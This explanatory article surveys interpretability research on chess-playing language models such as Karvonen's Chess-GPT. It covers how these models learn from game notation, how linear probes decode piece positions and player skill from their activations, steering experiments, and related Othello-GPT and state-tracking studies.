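# Linear board-state and player-skill representations in chess-playing language models

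## How a language model learns chess from game records, and what a linear probe measures

A transcript-trained chess model is a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that learns only to predict the next symbol in written records of chess games. Nobody gives it a board or the rules. Small models of this kind still learn to represent the position of every piece and an estimate of the players' skill in their internal activations, and a linear classifier can read out both. Karvonen (2024) reported both results in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* for two small networks, which he calls Chess-GPT.

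The idea came from a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues trained small transformers on Othello move sequences and tried to recover the board from their activations. This worked for a model trained on synthetic games, sampled at random from the tree of legal moves, but it worked poorly for one trained on 132,921 human games. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset was just too small. Far more chess games are on record, so he downloaded 16 million from Lichess, a free online chess site that publishes its archive.

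### What the network reads

The fragment "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" is in Portable Game Notation (PGN). Each move is written as a capital letter for the piece, such as N for knight, followed by the destination square. Pawn moves omit the piece letter. Here, a white pawn moves to e4, a black pawn moves to e5, and a white knight moves to f3.

Chess-GPT reads this fragment one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, the January 2024 blog post that preceded the paper, Karvonen explains that every training batch began with a semicolon to mark a new game. With the semicolon, the fragment is fourteen characters long, and at each character the network assigns a probability to each of the 32 possible next characters.

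Some of these predictions require almost no knowledge of chess. After "e5" and a space comes "2", and after "2" comes a full stop. But predicting the character after "2.N" requires information about the position. White has five legal knight moves here, Na3, Nc3, Ne2, Nf3 and Nh3, so the next character can only be a, c, e, f or h. Ne2 is legal only because the pawn that started on e2 moved on the first turn. After "2.Nf" the only legal continuation is 3. Predicting well also requires more than knowing which moves are legal, since people play Nf3 in this position far more often than Nh3, and strong and weak players choose different moves.

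The archive contains the players' ratings. In the sample record that Lichess publishes with its database, the header lists 2100 for White and 2000 for Black. Chess-GPT's training strings contain only the moves, without the headers.

Other studies use UCI notation, named after the Universal Chess Interface, a protocol for chess programs. In UCI, a move is written as the origin square followed by the destination square, so the same fragment becomes e2e4 e7e5 g1f3, with an extra letter when a pawn promotes (e7e8q). UCI does not name the piece, and PGN usually omits its origin square, so a reader needs to know the board position to interpret either record. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) uses this to test what a model tracks by giving it a plain prompt in a suitable notation. For example, if a prompt stops after f1 in the move f1b5, the model must supply a destination,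 and the legal destinations depend on which piece stands on f1.

Models also differ in how they split the text into tokens. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, encode each UCI move as a single token from a vocabulary of 20,482. The models in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) use two tokens for a move like e2e4 and three for a promotion. Chess-GPT generates moves one character at a time. The sampling routine in Karvonen's code repository, *chess_llm_interpretability*, draws characters until it reaches a space and takes the resulting string as the move.

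### Why the characters don't simply add up to a board

A linear function of the game record would give each character at each place in the record a fixed weight and add up the weights. No such function can compute the board, and four short games are enough to prove it. After 1.e4 e5, White plays either 2.Nf3 or 2.Ne2, and Black replies 2...Nc6. White then plays either 3.Na3, with the other knight, or 3.Ng1, returning the first knight to its starting square. Only the game with 2.Nf3 and 3.Na3 ends with a knight on f3.

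The four records have the same length and differ in just two places, so any weighted sum $s$ must satisfy

$$s(\text{Nf3},\text{Na3}) + s(\text{Ne2},\text{Ng1}) = s(\text{Nf3},\text{Ng1}) + s(\text{Ne2},\text{Na3}),$$

because both sides contain exactly the same characters. If $s$ is to equal 1 when a knight stands on f3 and 0 otherwise, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. (A classifier with a cutoff could still get this one case right, by demanding a high enough sum. But every capture, and every second move by the same piece, makes the effect of one character depend on earlier ones, and a full game has dozens of these.)

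*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that tracking a chess position from UCI moves is NC¹-complete. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the input length, and "complete" means that the chess problem is as hard as any in the class. The proof encodes the shuffling of five objects as sequences of chess moves, starting from a specially constructed position and ignoring the rule on draws by repetition. The result suggests that recovering the board takes real computation, but it covers the worst case in games of unlimited length, so a small transformer may still succeed on a forty-move game between club players.

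### From characters to probabilities

Inside Chess-GPT each character becomes a vector of 512 numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector:

$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(\ell-1)} + f_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, x_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position in the text, $\ell$ is the layer, and $f_\ell$ is what the layer computes from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones. The running total is called the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than overwrite it, so information added by layer 5 can remain there for layer 7 to use.

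After the last layer $L$, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one raw score, or logit, per character:

$$z = W_U\, x_t^{(L)}$$

$W_U$ has 32 rows of 512 numbers each. (Models of this type also rescale the vector just before this step; the formula leaves that out.) The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Dividing the probabilities of two characters $a$ and $b$ cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm gives their log-odds:

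$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot x_t^{(L)}$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of $W_U$ for the two characters. So the log-odds between, say, "f" and "c" after "2.N" are a linear function of the final residual-stream vector. That much follows from the architecture. But the 32 rows stand for characters only. No row stands for "knight on f3" or for "White is a strong player", and training adjusts the weights for a single purpose, to raise the probability of the character that actually came next.

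### How well Chess-GPT plays

Playing strength in chess has a standard scale, the Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score (a win counts 1, a draw ½) is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player is expected to score 50% against an equally rated opponent, 64% with a 100-point advantage and about 91% with a 400-point advantage. After each game, the player's rating rises if the result beat that expectation and falls if it fell short. The Lichess files label their ratings "Elo", but Lichess notes that they are Glicko-2 ratings, from a later system that also tracks each rating's uncertainty. Karvonen points out that Lichess ratings seem to run a few hundred points above those of other sites. The average in his training data is 1,690.

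Karvonen trained two versions on the 16 million games, about 6.5 billion characters, and tested both against Stockfish 16, a free chess engine, at its weakest setting (level 0).

| | 8-layer model | 16-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 50 million |
| Width of residual stream | 512 | 512 |
| Training | 72 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card | 38 hours on four |
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
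| Win rate against Stockfish level 0 | 46% | 64% |

The win rates count each draw as half a win. Stockfish's developers rate level 0 at 1,320 Elo with two minutes per move. Karvonen gave it a tenth of a second, found that the extra time makes little difference at this level, and estimated its rating at about 1,300. By the Elo formula, the two models would then be rated roughly 1,270 and 1,400. The models' input window holds 1,023 characters, or about 92 turns, so he stopped games at turn 90 and awarded the win to any side that Stockfish judged to be more than a pawn ahead.

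To test whether the models were reciting games they had seen, Karvonen searched the training data for a random sample of 100 games the models had played. By the tenth turn, no game in the sample matched any in the training data. This rules out playback of whole games, which was already unlikely because chess games diverge so quickly. It doesn't show whether the network tracks the board accurately or relies on many local habits that happen to suit the positions humans reach.

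Good results on human games can't settle this by themselves. Walker and Lyons trained several kinds of network, including a transformer, to output the complete game state after every move. Their largest models got at least 99.95% of states exactly right on human games, and 96.6% to 99.0% on random legal games of the same lengths. On the original random games, which are longer, one of these models got only 61% right. Unlike Chess-GPT, these networks were trained on the correct states, so their figures don't apply to Chess-GPT, but it probably shows a similar gap between human and random games.

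### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for the board inside the network. The experimenter runs the trained network over many games with its weights frozen, and saves the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and a chosen character. A chess program supplies the right answer for each saved vector, for instance what stands on f3. The experimenter then fits a matrix $W$ so that

$$P = \text{softmax}(W x)$$

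gives high probability to the right answer, and tests the fit on fresh games. Karvonen used 10,000 games to fit his probes and another 10,000 to test them, none of them from the network's own training set. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Othello version, by Nanda and colleagues, which has 64 separate probes, one per square, all reading the same vector.

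It matters which character's vector the probe reads. When White is to move, Karvonen reads the vector at the full stop after the move number. In the fragment, this is the full stop in "2.", after both first moves and before White's next move. For UCI models, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* uses the last token of each move, because the move isn't complete until then.

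A linear probe gives better evidence of what the language model has computed than a small neural network would, even though the neural network would fit the labels better. If the residual stream held only a list of the moves so far, a powerful enough probe could replay them and work out the board on its own, so its high accuracy wouldn't show that the language model had computed the board. A linear probe can only weight 512 numbers and add them up, and the board isn't a weighted sum of the moves. If a linear probe succeeds, the language model has most likely already computed the board.

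A probe's accuracy needs a baseline because many squares are easy to guess. The middle of the board is often empty, and kings tend to stay near home. A probe can also sometimes extract a surprising amount of information from a network with random weights, which transforms its input in nonlinear ways. The experimenter therefore fits the same probe to an untrained copy of the network and attributes only the difference between the two scores to training. For piece positions, probes on untrained copies of Chess-GPT reach about 75% accuracy per square, compared with more than 99% after training.

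*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies a much larger chess transformer, with 270 million parameters. It uses a probe to detect absolute pins, where a piece can't legally move because it shields its king. It compares this probe with an untrained network, a probe fitted to random labels, and a bitboard, which encodes the raw position as ones and zeros. The random-label baseline shows how much a probe can achieve by memorising, and the bitboard baseline shows how much of the answer was already linear in the position.

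Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the information is present. The later layers may never use that information, which could be a by-product of some other computation. Or the probe may be detecting something correlated with the property. Karvonen acknowledged in the blog post that his skill probe might be detecting a feature that mostly correlates with skill. He also wrote that interventions would strengthen the evidence, and the paper added them.

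### Steering

The intervention is steering, and it is plain vector addition. While the network runs, the experimenter replaces the residual-stream vector $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction in the 512-dimensional space and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. The input text stays the same. If $v$ really carries the property that the probe found, and if later layers use it, then the output should change in the way the property predicts.

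There are two common ways to get $v$. One is to use the probe's weights for a property such as "my pawn on c2", which are a list of 512 numbers and so define a direction. The other, contrastive activations, doesn't require a probe. It takes the difference between the average activations over many games of one kind and the average over many games of another kind. Karvonen used both methods. He also found that too large an $\alpha$ makes the network produce illegal moves and random characters, so an experiment has to check that the intervention changed the intended property and didn't just damage the model.

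Changing a network's output by pushing its activations along a direction is better evidence that the network uses a concept than a successful probe is. This test also needs a baseline, though, because a vector can change the output for reasons unrelated to its label. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, pushing activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of positions, but two control experiments, one using a placebo direction for a broader concept, cast doubt on whether that change showed that the network uses information about pins.

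## Decoding the position of the pieces

The earliest evidence that a transcript-trained model can track the board came from the prompts that Toshniwal and colleagues used in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. Walker and Lyons write that the study used probes of the internal board state, but Karvonen correctly writes that it did not investigate internal representations. The study first appeared as "Learning Chess Blindfolded", which is also its title as a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022). The thesis explains that a suitable notation makes it possible to test the world state without extra probing machinery. The confusion probably comes from the chapter's use of the word "probing" for prompts.

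Prompting can show that a model has information about where a bishop stands, but not at which layer that information becomes available or whether its representation is linear. Work on those questions began with another board game, Othello.

### Othello and the choice of labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc changes the colour of every opposing disc that it traps in a line against another disc of the mover's colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues looked for this board inside Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained only on move sequences. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes the original probes as 64 two-layer neural networks, one per tile, each of which classified its tile as black, white or blank. These probes recovered the board accurately but linear probes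 did poorly, so the board seemed to be stored in a non-linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes had failed because of how the tiles were labelled. When they relabelled each tile as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player to move, the probes worked.

Why would new names for the same discs matter so much? Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with black as +1, is then the product

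$$c = m\,t.$$

Suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ along two separate directions. A linear probe for colour can compute only a weighted sum $am + bt + k$. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are both +1 or both −1, and the sums for those two cases add up to $2k$. It is white when the signs differ, and the sums for those two cases also add up to $2k$. To separate the colours, the probe would have to give positive sums for black and negative sums for white, so $2k$ would have to be both positive and negative. Li and colleagues' probes could still recover the colour because a two-layer network can multiply $m$ by $t$.

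The mine/yours labels also suit the task, since the rules for a legal Othello move depend only on which discs belong to the player moving. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested linear probes with these labels at every layer of Othello-GPT. Accuracy was already 90.8% after the first layer and rose to 99.5% by the sixth. Identifying the empty tiles is the easy part. A filled Othello tile never becomes empty again, so a tile is empty exactly when no earlier move was played there (apart from the four central tiles, which start full). The model can determine this with a simple sum over the moves. Chess squares empty and fill again throughout the game, so a chess model needs more computation to determine which squares are occupied.

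Nanda and colleagues also found linear representations of which discs a move flips, and signs that the network gradually refines its features across layers. They suggested that the representations are linear because a matrix multiplication can easily pick out a different set of linear features for each neuron that follows.

### Karvonen's probes

For each layer of Chess-GPT, Karvonen fitted 64 softmax probes, one per square. Each probe has a 512 by 13 weight matrix and classifies its square into one of 13 classes, which are empty and the six piece types in each colour. He made five passes through the 10,000 games used for fitting.

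Karvonen fitted one group of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's, and gives the Othello result as his reason. On White's moves, "white knight" and "my knight" are the same label, so the probes would do equally well whether Chess-GPT stores a piece's colour or its relation to the mover. His accuracies therefore don't show that the mine/yours encoding carries over to chess. Fitting a single group of probes on all moves, once with each set of labels, would be one way to test this, but he doesn't report that comparison.

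The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model. On untrained copies of the two networks, the best results were 74.7% and 75.0%. The probes on the trained models therefore got less than one of the board's 64 squares wrong on average, compared with about sixteen for the untrained copies.

Karvonen had suspected that Li and colleagues got poor results with human Othello games because they had too little data. His chess results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because he changed the game and the notation as well as the size of the dataset.

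The decoded board is most accurate at layer 6 of the 8-layer model, and the 16-layer model doesn't reach a comparable level until layer 12. Both layers are about three quarters of the way through their models, though two networks are too few to establish a rule. The deeper model takes twice as many layers to compute the board and ends up representing it slightly more accurately. Karvonen had expected an efficient network to compute the board as early as possible and leave the remaining layers to choose a move.

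A probe can have high average accuracy and still fail on rare pieces, since empty squares are common and a board has at most a few queens. Karvonen therefore also reports F1 scores for each kind of piece. An F1 score combines precision (the share of squares labelled "queen" that hold one) with recall (the share of queens that the probe finds), and it is high only if both are high. The scores below come from layers 6 and 12, with the untrained 16-layer network for comparison.

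| Piece | 8-layer, mover's | 8-layer, opponent's | 16-layer, mover's | 16-layer, opponent's | Untrained, mover's | Untrained, opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.631 | 0.602 |
| Knight | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.499 | 0.473 |
| Bishop | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| Rook | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.646 | 0.647 |
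| Queen | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| King | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.644 | 0.667 |

The scores for empty squares are 0.993 and 0.997 in the trained models and about 0.82 in the untrained ones, so empty squares account for much of the untrained network's 75%.

The probes score only slightly lower on the opponent's pieces than on the mover's. Averaged over the six piece types, the scores are 0.983 for the opponent's pieces and 0.993 for the mover's in the 8-layer model, and 0.990 and 0.997 in the 16-layer model. This small difference counts against the idea that the probes merely detect which moves the network is considering, because the opponent's pieces affect the mover's next move only indirectly, as possible captures, obstacles and sources of check.

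### From squares to whole boards

At a square accuracy of 99.6%, a 64-square board has an average of $64 \times 0.004 = 0.256$ errors. A board is wrong if it has at least one error, so at most 25.6% of boards can be wrong and at least 74% must be entirely right. If errors on different squares were independent, $0.996^{64}$, or 77%, of boards would be entirely right.

| | 16-layer model | 8-layer model |
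|---|---|---|
| Square accuracy | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Average errors per board | 0.256 | 0.576 |
| Boards entirely right, at least | 74% | 42% |
| If errors are independent | 77% | 56% |
| If every wrong board has two errors | 87% | 71% |

(The published accuracies are rounded, so the minimum for each model could be about three points higher or lower.)

The last row is there because the probe's errors tend to come in pairs. If the probe still places a knight on g1 after the knight has moved to f3, it gets both squares wrong. For a given number of wrong squares, more boards are error-free when the errors cluster.

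These figures measure the probe's accuracy, and the network may represent the board more accurately than the probe can decode it. The 64 classifiers work separately, so they can place two white kings on one board, or none. A decoder that enforced such constraints could correct some of the errors. The 16-layer model makes legal moves 99.8% of the time, which is probably more often than its decoded boards are entirely correct. This can happen because many moves stay legal when one distant square is wrong.

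### A second chess model

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger network and a different notation. They trained a 12-layer model with a residual stream of 768 numbers on the 94 million games played on Lichess in June 2023. The model reads each UCI move as separate square tokens, plus another token for any promotion. Its suggested moves are legal 99.9% of the time, compared with 97.7% for Toshniwal and colleagues' model, and most of the illegal ones come straight after a pawn promotion.

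Davis and colleagues fitted separate probes for five phases of a full move: White's starting square, White's destination, Black's starting square, Black's destination, and promotions. They labelled pieces as White or Black rather than mine or yours, reasoning that the two sides play very differently in chess, unlike in Othello. But each of the four main phases belongs to one player, so the two labellings are equivalent within each of those phases too.

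They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 12,288. Researchers use such dictionaries hoping that each feature will correspond to one concept. The table gives the percentage of squares that linear probes classified correctly from the original activations and from the dictionary features.

| Layer | Embeddings | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
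|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 78 | 82 | 90 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 94 |
| Autoencoder features | – | 77 | 78 | 78 | 81 | 84 | 88 | 87 |

The embeddings provide a baseline because, before the first layer, the vector at a token contains only that token and its place in the sequence. From this information alone, a probe gets 78% of squares right. The network's layers raise the accuracy to 95%.

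At 95% accuracy per square, a board has 3.2 wrong squares on average, and only about 4% of boards would be entirely right if errors were independent. Chess-GPT's probes did far better, although the model Davis and colleagues studied plays legal moves slightly more often. Their result may be weaker because they fitted the probes only on activations from the last few tokens of each game, while the figures for Chess-GPT cover positions from all stages. The notation and the networks also differ, so the gap isn't good evidence that the larger model tracks the board less accurately.

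The autoencoder features never reach the accuracy that the original activations allow at layer 3. Davis and colleagues think this is because nothing in an autoencoder's training favours features that match pieces, colours and squares, so it groups unrelated things whenever that helps reproduce the activations. A simpler cause may be that only about 14 features are active at once on average, while a chess position can contain 32 pieces, so there are often too few active features to represent each piece separately. Davis and colleagues doubt that information lost through sparsity is the main problem, and the autoencoders do reproduce the activations closely by overall similarity, but the small part they miss might still contain much of the information about the board.

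### How the layers could compute a board

Some of the work that the early layers must do follows from the notation. In UCI, whether a square is occupied depends almost entirely on the latest move that names it. If that move started on e5, then e5 is empty. If it ended there, e5 holds a piece of whichever side made the move. (Castling and en passant captures change squares that the move doesn't name.)

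The type of piece takes more steps to find. After the white moves g1f3, f3e5 and e5c6, the piece on c6 can be traced back to e5, then f3, then g1, where a knight starts. A network that traces the piece one move at a time needs a lookup for each move, and the lookups have to happen in successive layers. In PGN, the "N" in "Nc6" gives the type directly, but the network has to work out which knight could have made the move and mark its old square as empty.

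The gradual rise in accuracy over the first layers is consistent with this kind of stepwise computation, but a probe can't confirm it because it detects only what is present at each layer. In the 2025 workshop paper *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei argues that earlier research had found the linear boards but not the mechanism that produces them, and proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN computes the board state.

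### Directions with parts in common

A probe with 13 classes on 64 squares has 832 directions. Two studies suggest that these directions share components, so the network may not have to learn "white knight on f3" separately from "black knight on f3" and "white knight on g5".

Davis and colleagues write that the weights of a probe for piece and colour together are close to the sum of the weights of two simpler probes, one for type and one for colour. For a single square,

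$$w_{\text{white knight}} \approx u_{\text{knight}} + v_{\text{white}}.$$

If each piece vector were exactly the sum of a type vector and a colour vector, six type vectors and two colour vectors could replace the twelve piece vectors. The white knight and black knight vectors would differ by $v_{\text{white}} - v_{\text{black}}$, as would the white bishop and black bishop vectors. Because the probe ends in a softmax, which turns sums into products, its probabilities for type and colour would be independent, given that the square is occupied. It couldn't assign high probabilities to a white knight and a black bishop while almost ruling out a white bishop, though this matters little when one piece is nearly certain. Davis and colleagues make the claim in their introduction but don't measure how close the approximation is, so it is weaker evidence than the probe accuracies.

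The other study concerns structure shared between squares, and it returns to Othello-GPT. The usual linear probe there has 192 directions, for 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with a probe built from shared parts. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label (mover's disc, opponent's disc or empty). It also learns a linear map $M$ that turns an activation vector $h$ into a matrix $B = M(h)$. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

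$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B\, f_c .$$

The probe uses the same $f_c$ for all 64 squares and the same $r_s$ for all three labels. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, it reached 99% accuracy, the same as the ordinary linear probes, but used 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

That result would mean little with 64 numbers per square. As Lee and colleagues point out, each square could then have its own dimension, and the new probe would only be the old one in another form. Below 64, the squares have to share dimensions, but in a comparison at 56 numbers per square, the directions the probe implies still point nearly the same way as those of the independently trained linear probes. Lee and colleagues also checked whether the linear probe's weights simply have low rank, meaning that a few common directions can approximate all of them. A general low-rank approximation with about as many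 parameters as the probe with 52 numbers per square reached only 85%.

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues took as many of the closest vectors as the square has neighbours on the board, and found that about 60% of them belonged to real neighbours. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. To see how much of this came from the method, they repeated the analysis on artificial activations with no built-in geometry. They gave each combination of square and label a random vector and added up the 64 that described a position. A probe also read these boards with 99% accuracy, but the distances explained only 24% of the variation. High probe accuracy is therefore not evidence, on its own, that a representation reflects the board's geometry.

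Lee and colleagues show how the linear directions can be factored. They don't claim that Othello-GPT computes with such products or keeps separate spaces for squares and colours. Chess would be a more demanding case because each square has 13 possible labels instead of three.

### One position, many move orders

A board representation should depend on the position and not on how the game got there. The UCI sequences e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 and g1f3 b8c6 e2e4 e7e5 put the same pieces on the same squares. Davis and colleagues tested whether their network gives such sequences similar activations. They took 200,000 move sequences, grouped those that ended in the same arrangement of pieces, kept the groups with enough members, and measured the cosine similarity within each group. (This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

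Before the first layer, vectors for the same position were 0.04 more similar than vectors in general. This difference grew to 0.54 at layer 7 and 0.70 at layer 12, and at every layer it was larger than in any of 1,000 random resamplings. Davis and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is path independent.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. Two sequences that reach the same position usually have the same length and share most of their moves, so their activations would be more alike than those of two random games even if the network stored only a list of moves. A stricter test would compare games that have nearly the same moves but end in different positions. In the last layers, the activations could also be similar just because the network has to predict similar next moves from the same position.

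Complete path independence would be wrong for chess. If White's king has moved and come back, the pieces stand as before but White can no longer castle. A network that gave both histories identical vectors would lose information needed to determine which moves are legal.

### Exact boards

In Walker and Lyons's state-tracking benchmark, networks output 75 labels after each move, 64 for the squares and 11 for whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant and two move counters. Unlike Chess-GPT, these networks learned from the correct labels, but Walker and Lyons report exact counts of fully correct states, which the probe studies do not.

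On human games, a two-layer transformer in the benchmark got 99.45% of labels right, similar to the accuracy of Chess-GPT's probes, and got every label right in 74.4% of states. With 75 labels per state, the earlier arithmetic gives at least 59% of states entirely right, or 66% if errors are independent. The actual figure was higher because errors clustered, averaging about 1.6 per wrong state. If Chess-GPT's probe errors clustered to the same degree, about 84% of the 16-layer model's boards and 64% of the 8-layer model's would be entirely right. This is a rough estimate because the degree of clustering comes from a different network and a slightly different set of labels. The two-layer transformer tracked only 12% of games from start to finish without a mistake.

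On random legal games the gap between labels and states gets much wider. The benchmark's largest transformer, with six layers, got 99.3% of labels right on the original random games but only 72.9% of states. The counters cause part of the trouble. Counting only the 64 squares, it got 81.3% of boards right. Its errors also pile up as a game goes on:

| Steps into a random game | Labels right | States entirely right |
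|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| 80–100 | 99.85% | 89.75% |
| 240–260 | 99.56% | 72.82% |
| 400–420 | 96.04% | 0.04% |

Chess-GPT's input holds at most about 184 single moves, so the last two rows don't apply to it. Averaging could still hide a similar decline in a probe's accuracy within that limit, and Karvonen doesn't report accuracy by move number. Early positions are also more likely to have appeared in the training data. Walker and Lyons took the moves leading up to each position in their human test games and found that 17% of these sequences also occurred in the training data. Excluding them barely changed the scores of their largest models, so memorised openings don't explain the near-perfect scores on human games, although habits of human play still might.

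An exact match may be too strict a standard for some purposes. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes scoring a predicted board by comparing the legal continuations it allows with those of the true board. Unlike square accuracy, this measure distinguishes between leaving out a blocked pawn in the corner, which can have little effect on the score, and misplacing a piece so that it gives check, which can rule out most of the legal moves.

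## Decoding the strength of the players

Strong and weak players choose different moves from the same position. Chess-GPT's input never includes a rating, but Karvonen expected the network to estimate the players' skill because the estimate would improve its predictions.

### Why estimating skill improves prediction

Write $h$ for the moves so far, $s$ for the player's skill level and $m$ for a possible next move. The probability of $m$ is an average over skill levels, weighted by how likely each level is given the moves so far:

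$$P(m \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,P(m \mid s, h)$$

Each new move changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$P(s \mid h, m) = \frac{P(s \mid h)\,P(m \mid s, h)}{P(m \mid h)}$$

An invented example with two skill levels shows the effect. At first the player is equally likely to be strong or weak. The player then makes a blunder that strong players make 2% of the time and weak players 8%. The chance that the player is strong falls to

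$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.08} = 0.20.$$

The next position has a good move that strong players find 60% of the time and weak players 30%. A predictor that ignored the blunder would give this move a probability of 45%. One that had used the blunder to lower the chance that the player is strong to 20% would give it $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.3$, or 36%. If the player finds the move, the chance that the player is strong rises to one third.

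The better prediction saves only about 0.02 bits on average in this example, but similar savings recur throughout every game, and Chess-GPT trained on 16 million games.

Each move without such a blunder is only weak evidence that the player is strong, multiplying the odds by 0.98/0.92, or about 1.065. From even odds, ten of these moves raise the probability to 65%, and twenty-five raise it to 83%. Karvonen read the skill estimate only between turns 25 and 35, because he thought skill would be hard to predict early in a game.

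Human players of different strengths tend to choose different moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes nine networks called Maia, each trained on human games from a single 100-point rating band. Each network predicted moves best for players rated near its own band. The tests skipped the first five moves by each player, so memorised openings can't explain much of this pattern.

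The same kind of average applies outside chess. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses it for sequences generated by a process with hidden states, and calls the set of weights the belief state. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) explains that a network might track these weights even when they make no difference to the next token, because they can matter for a later one. In chess, for example, players of almost any strength will recapture a queen, so skill hardly affects that prediction, but it may affect the prediction of the following move.

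This argument doesn't imply that the estimate will be linear. The 2024 study describes a network with hand-picked parameters that solves its prediction task perfectly without a linear belief state, and treats the linear form in trained transformers as an empirical finding. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) found the linear form again using text with a planted hidden variable, for which the ideal weights are known. A linear regression recovered those weights from the residual stream, although the network's version was noisier. Nobody knows the ideal weights for human chess games, so a chess probe has to target the player's rating instead, which even a perfect predictor couldn't recover exactly from thirty moves.

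### Predicting the rating

Karvonen first fitted a linear regression that predicts White's rating from Chess-GPT's activations. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the same regression on an untrained network. For scale, *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) notes that a Lichess player rated 200 points above the opponent should win 75% of the time.

The narrow range of ratings makes the untrained network look better than it is. Most of the games have ratings between 1550 and 1900, and the average is 1690. A regression that ignored the activations and always predicted 1690 would be within 210 points for most games.

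Karvonen doesn't give the average error of that constant guess, but it may be close to 215. In a bell-shaped distribution, guessing the average is off by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, so an error of 215 would imply a standard deviation of about 270 points. Nearly half of the ratings would then fall between 1550 and 1900, slightly less than the majority he reports. The untrained network's activations may therefore contain very little information about the player, even though the error looks fairly low.

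In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) used 1.2 million Lichess games to train a network specifically to estimate ratings. Its average error was 182 points when it was given the moves and the players' remaining time, and 239 from the moves alone. The raw errors aren't comparable with Karvonen's 150, because the ratings in Omori and Tadepalli's data are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 366.

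Using the moves alone, Omori and Tadepalli's purpose-built network reduced the error by 31% relative to their baseline of 346 points for guessing the average rating. Karvonen's probe of Chess-GPT improves on the untrained network by 30%. But the 346-point baseline looks too high. The same paper gives the baseline's mean squared error, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 428 points, while guessing the average should give about 366, the standard deviation. With a sounder baseline, the purpose-built network's improvement would probably be smaller, so Karvonen's probe seems to do about as well or better. The comparison is loose because the games differ and Omori and Tadepalli's network gives an estimate after every move, including early ones.

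### Telling weak players from strong ones

To get a clearer contrast, Karvonen fitted a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. He had tried slightly different cut-offs in the blog post. The table gives the percentage of players classified correctly.

| | Cut-offs | 8-layer, trained | 8-layer, untrained | 16-layer, trained | 16-layer, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
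| Blog post | 1516 and 2029 | 88.0 | 65.8 | 89.2 | 66.5 |
| Paper | 1550 and 2050 | 88.6 | 70.2 | 90.5 | 69.3 |

The trained networks do much better than the untrained ones in both versions, though the gap is a little smaller in the paper.

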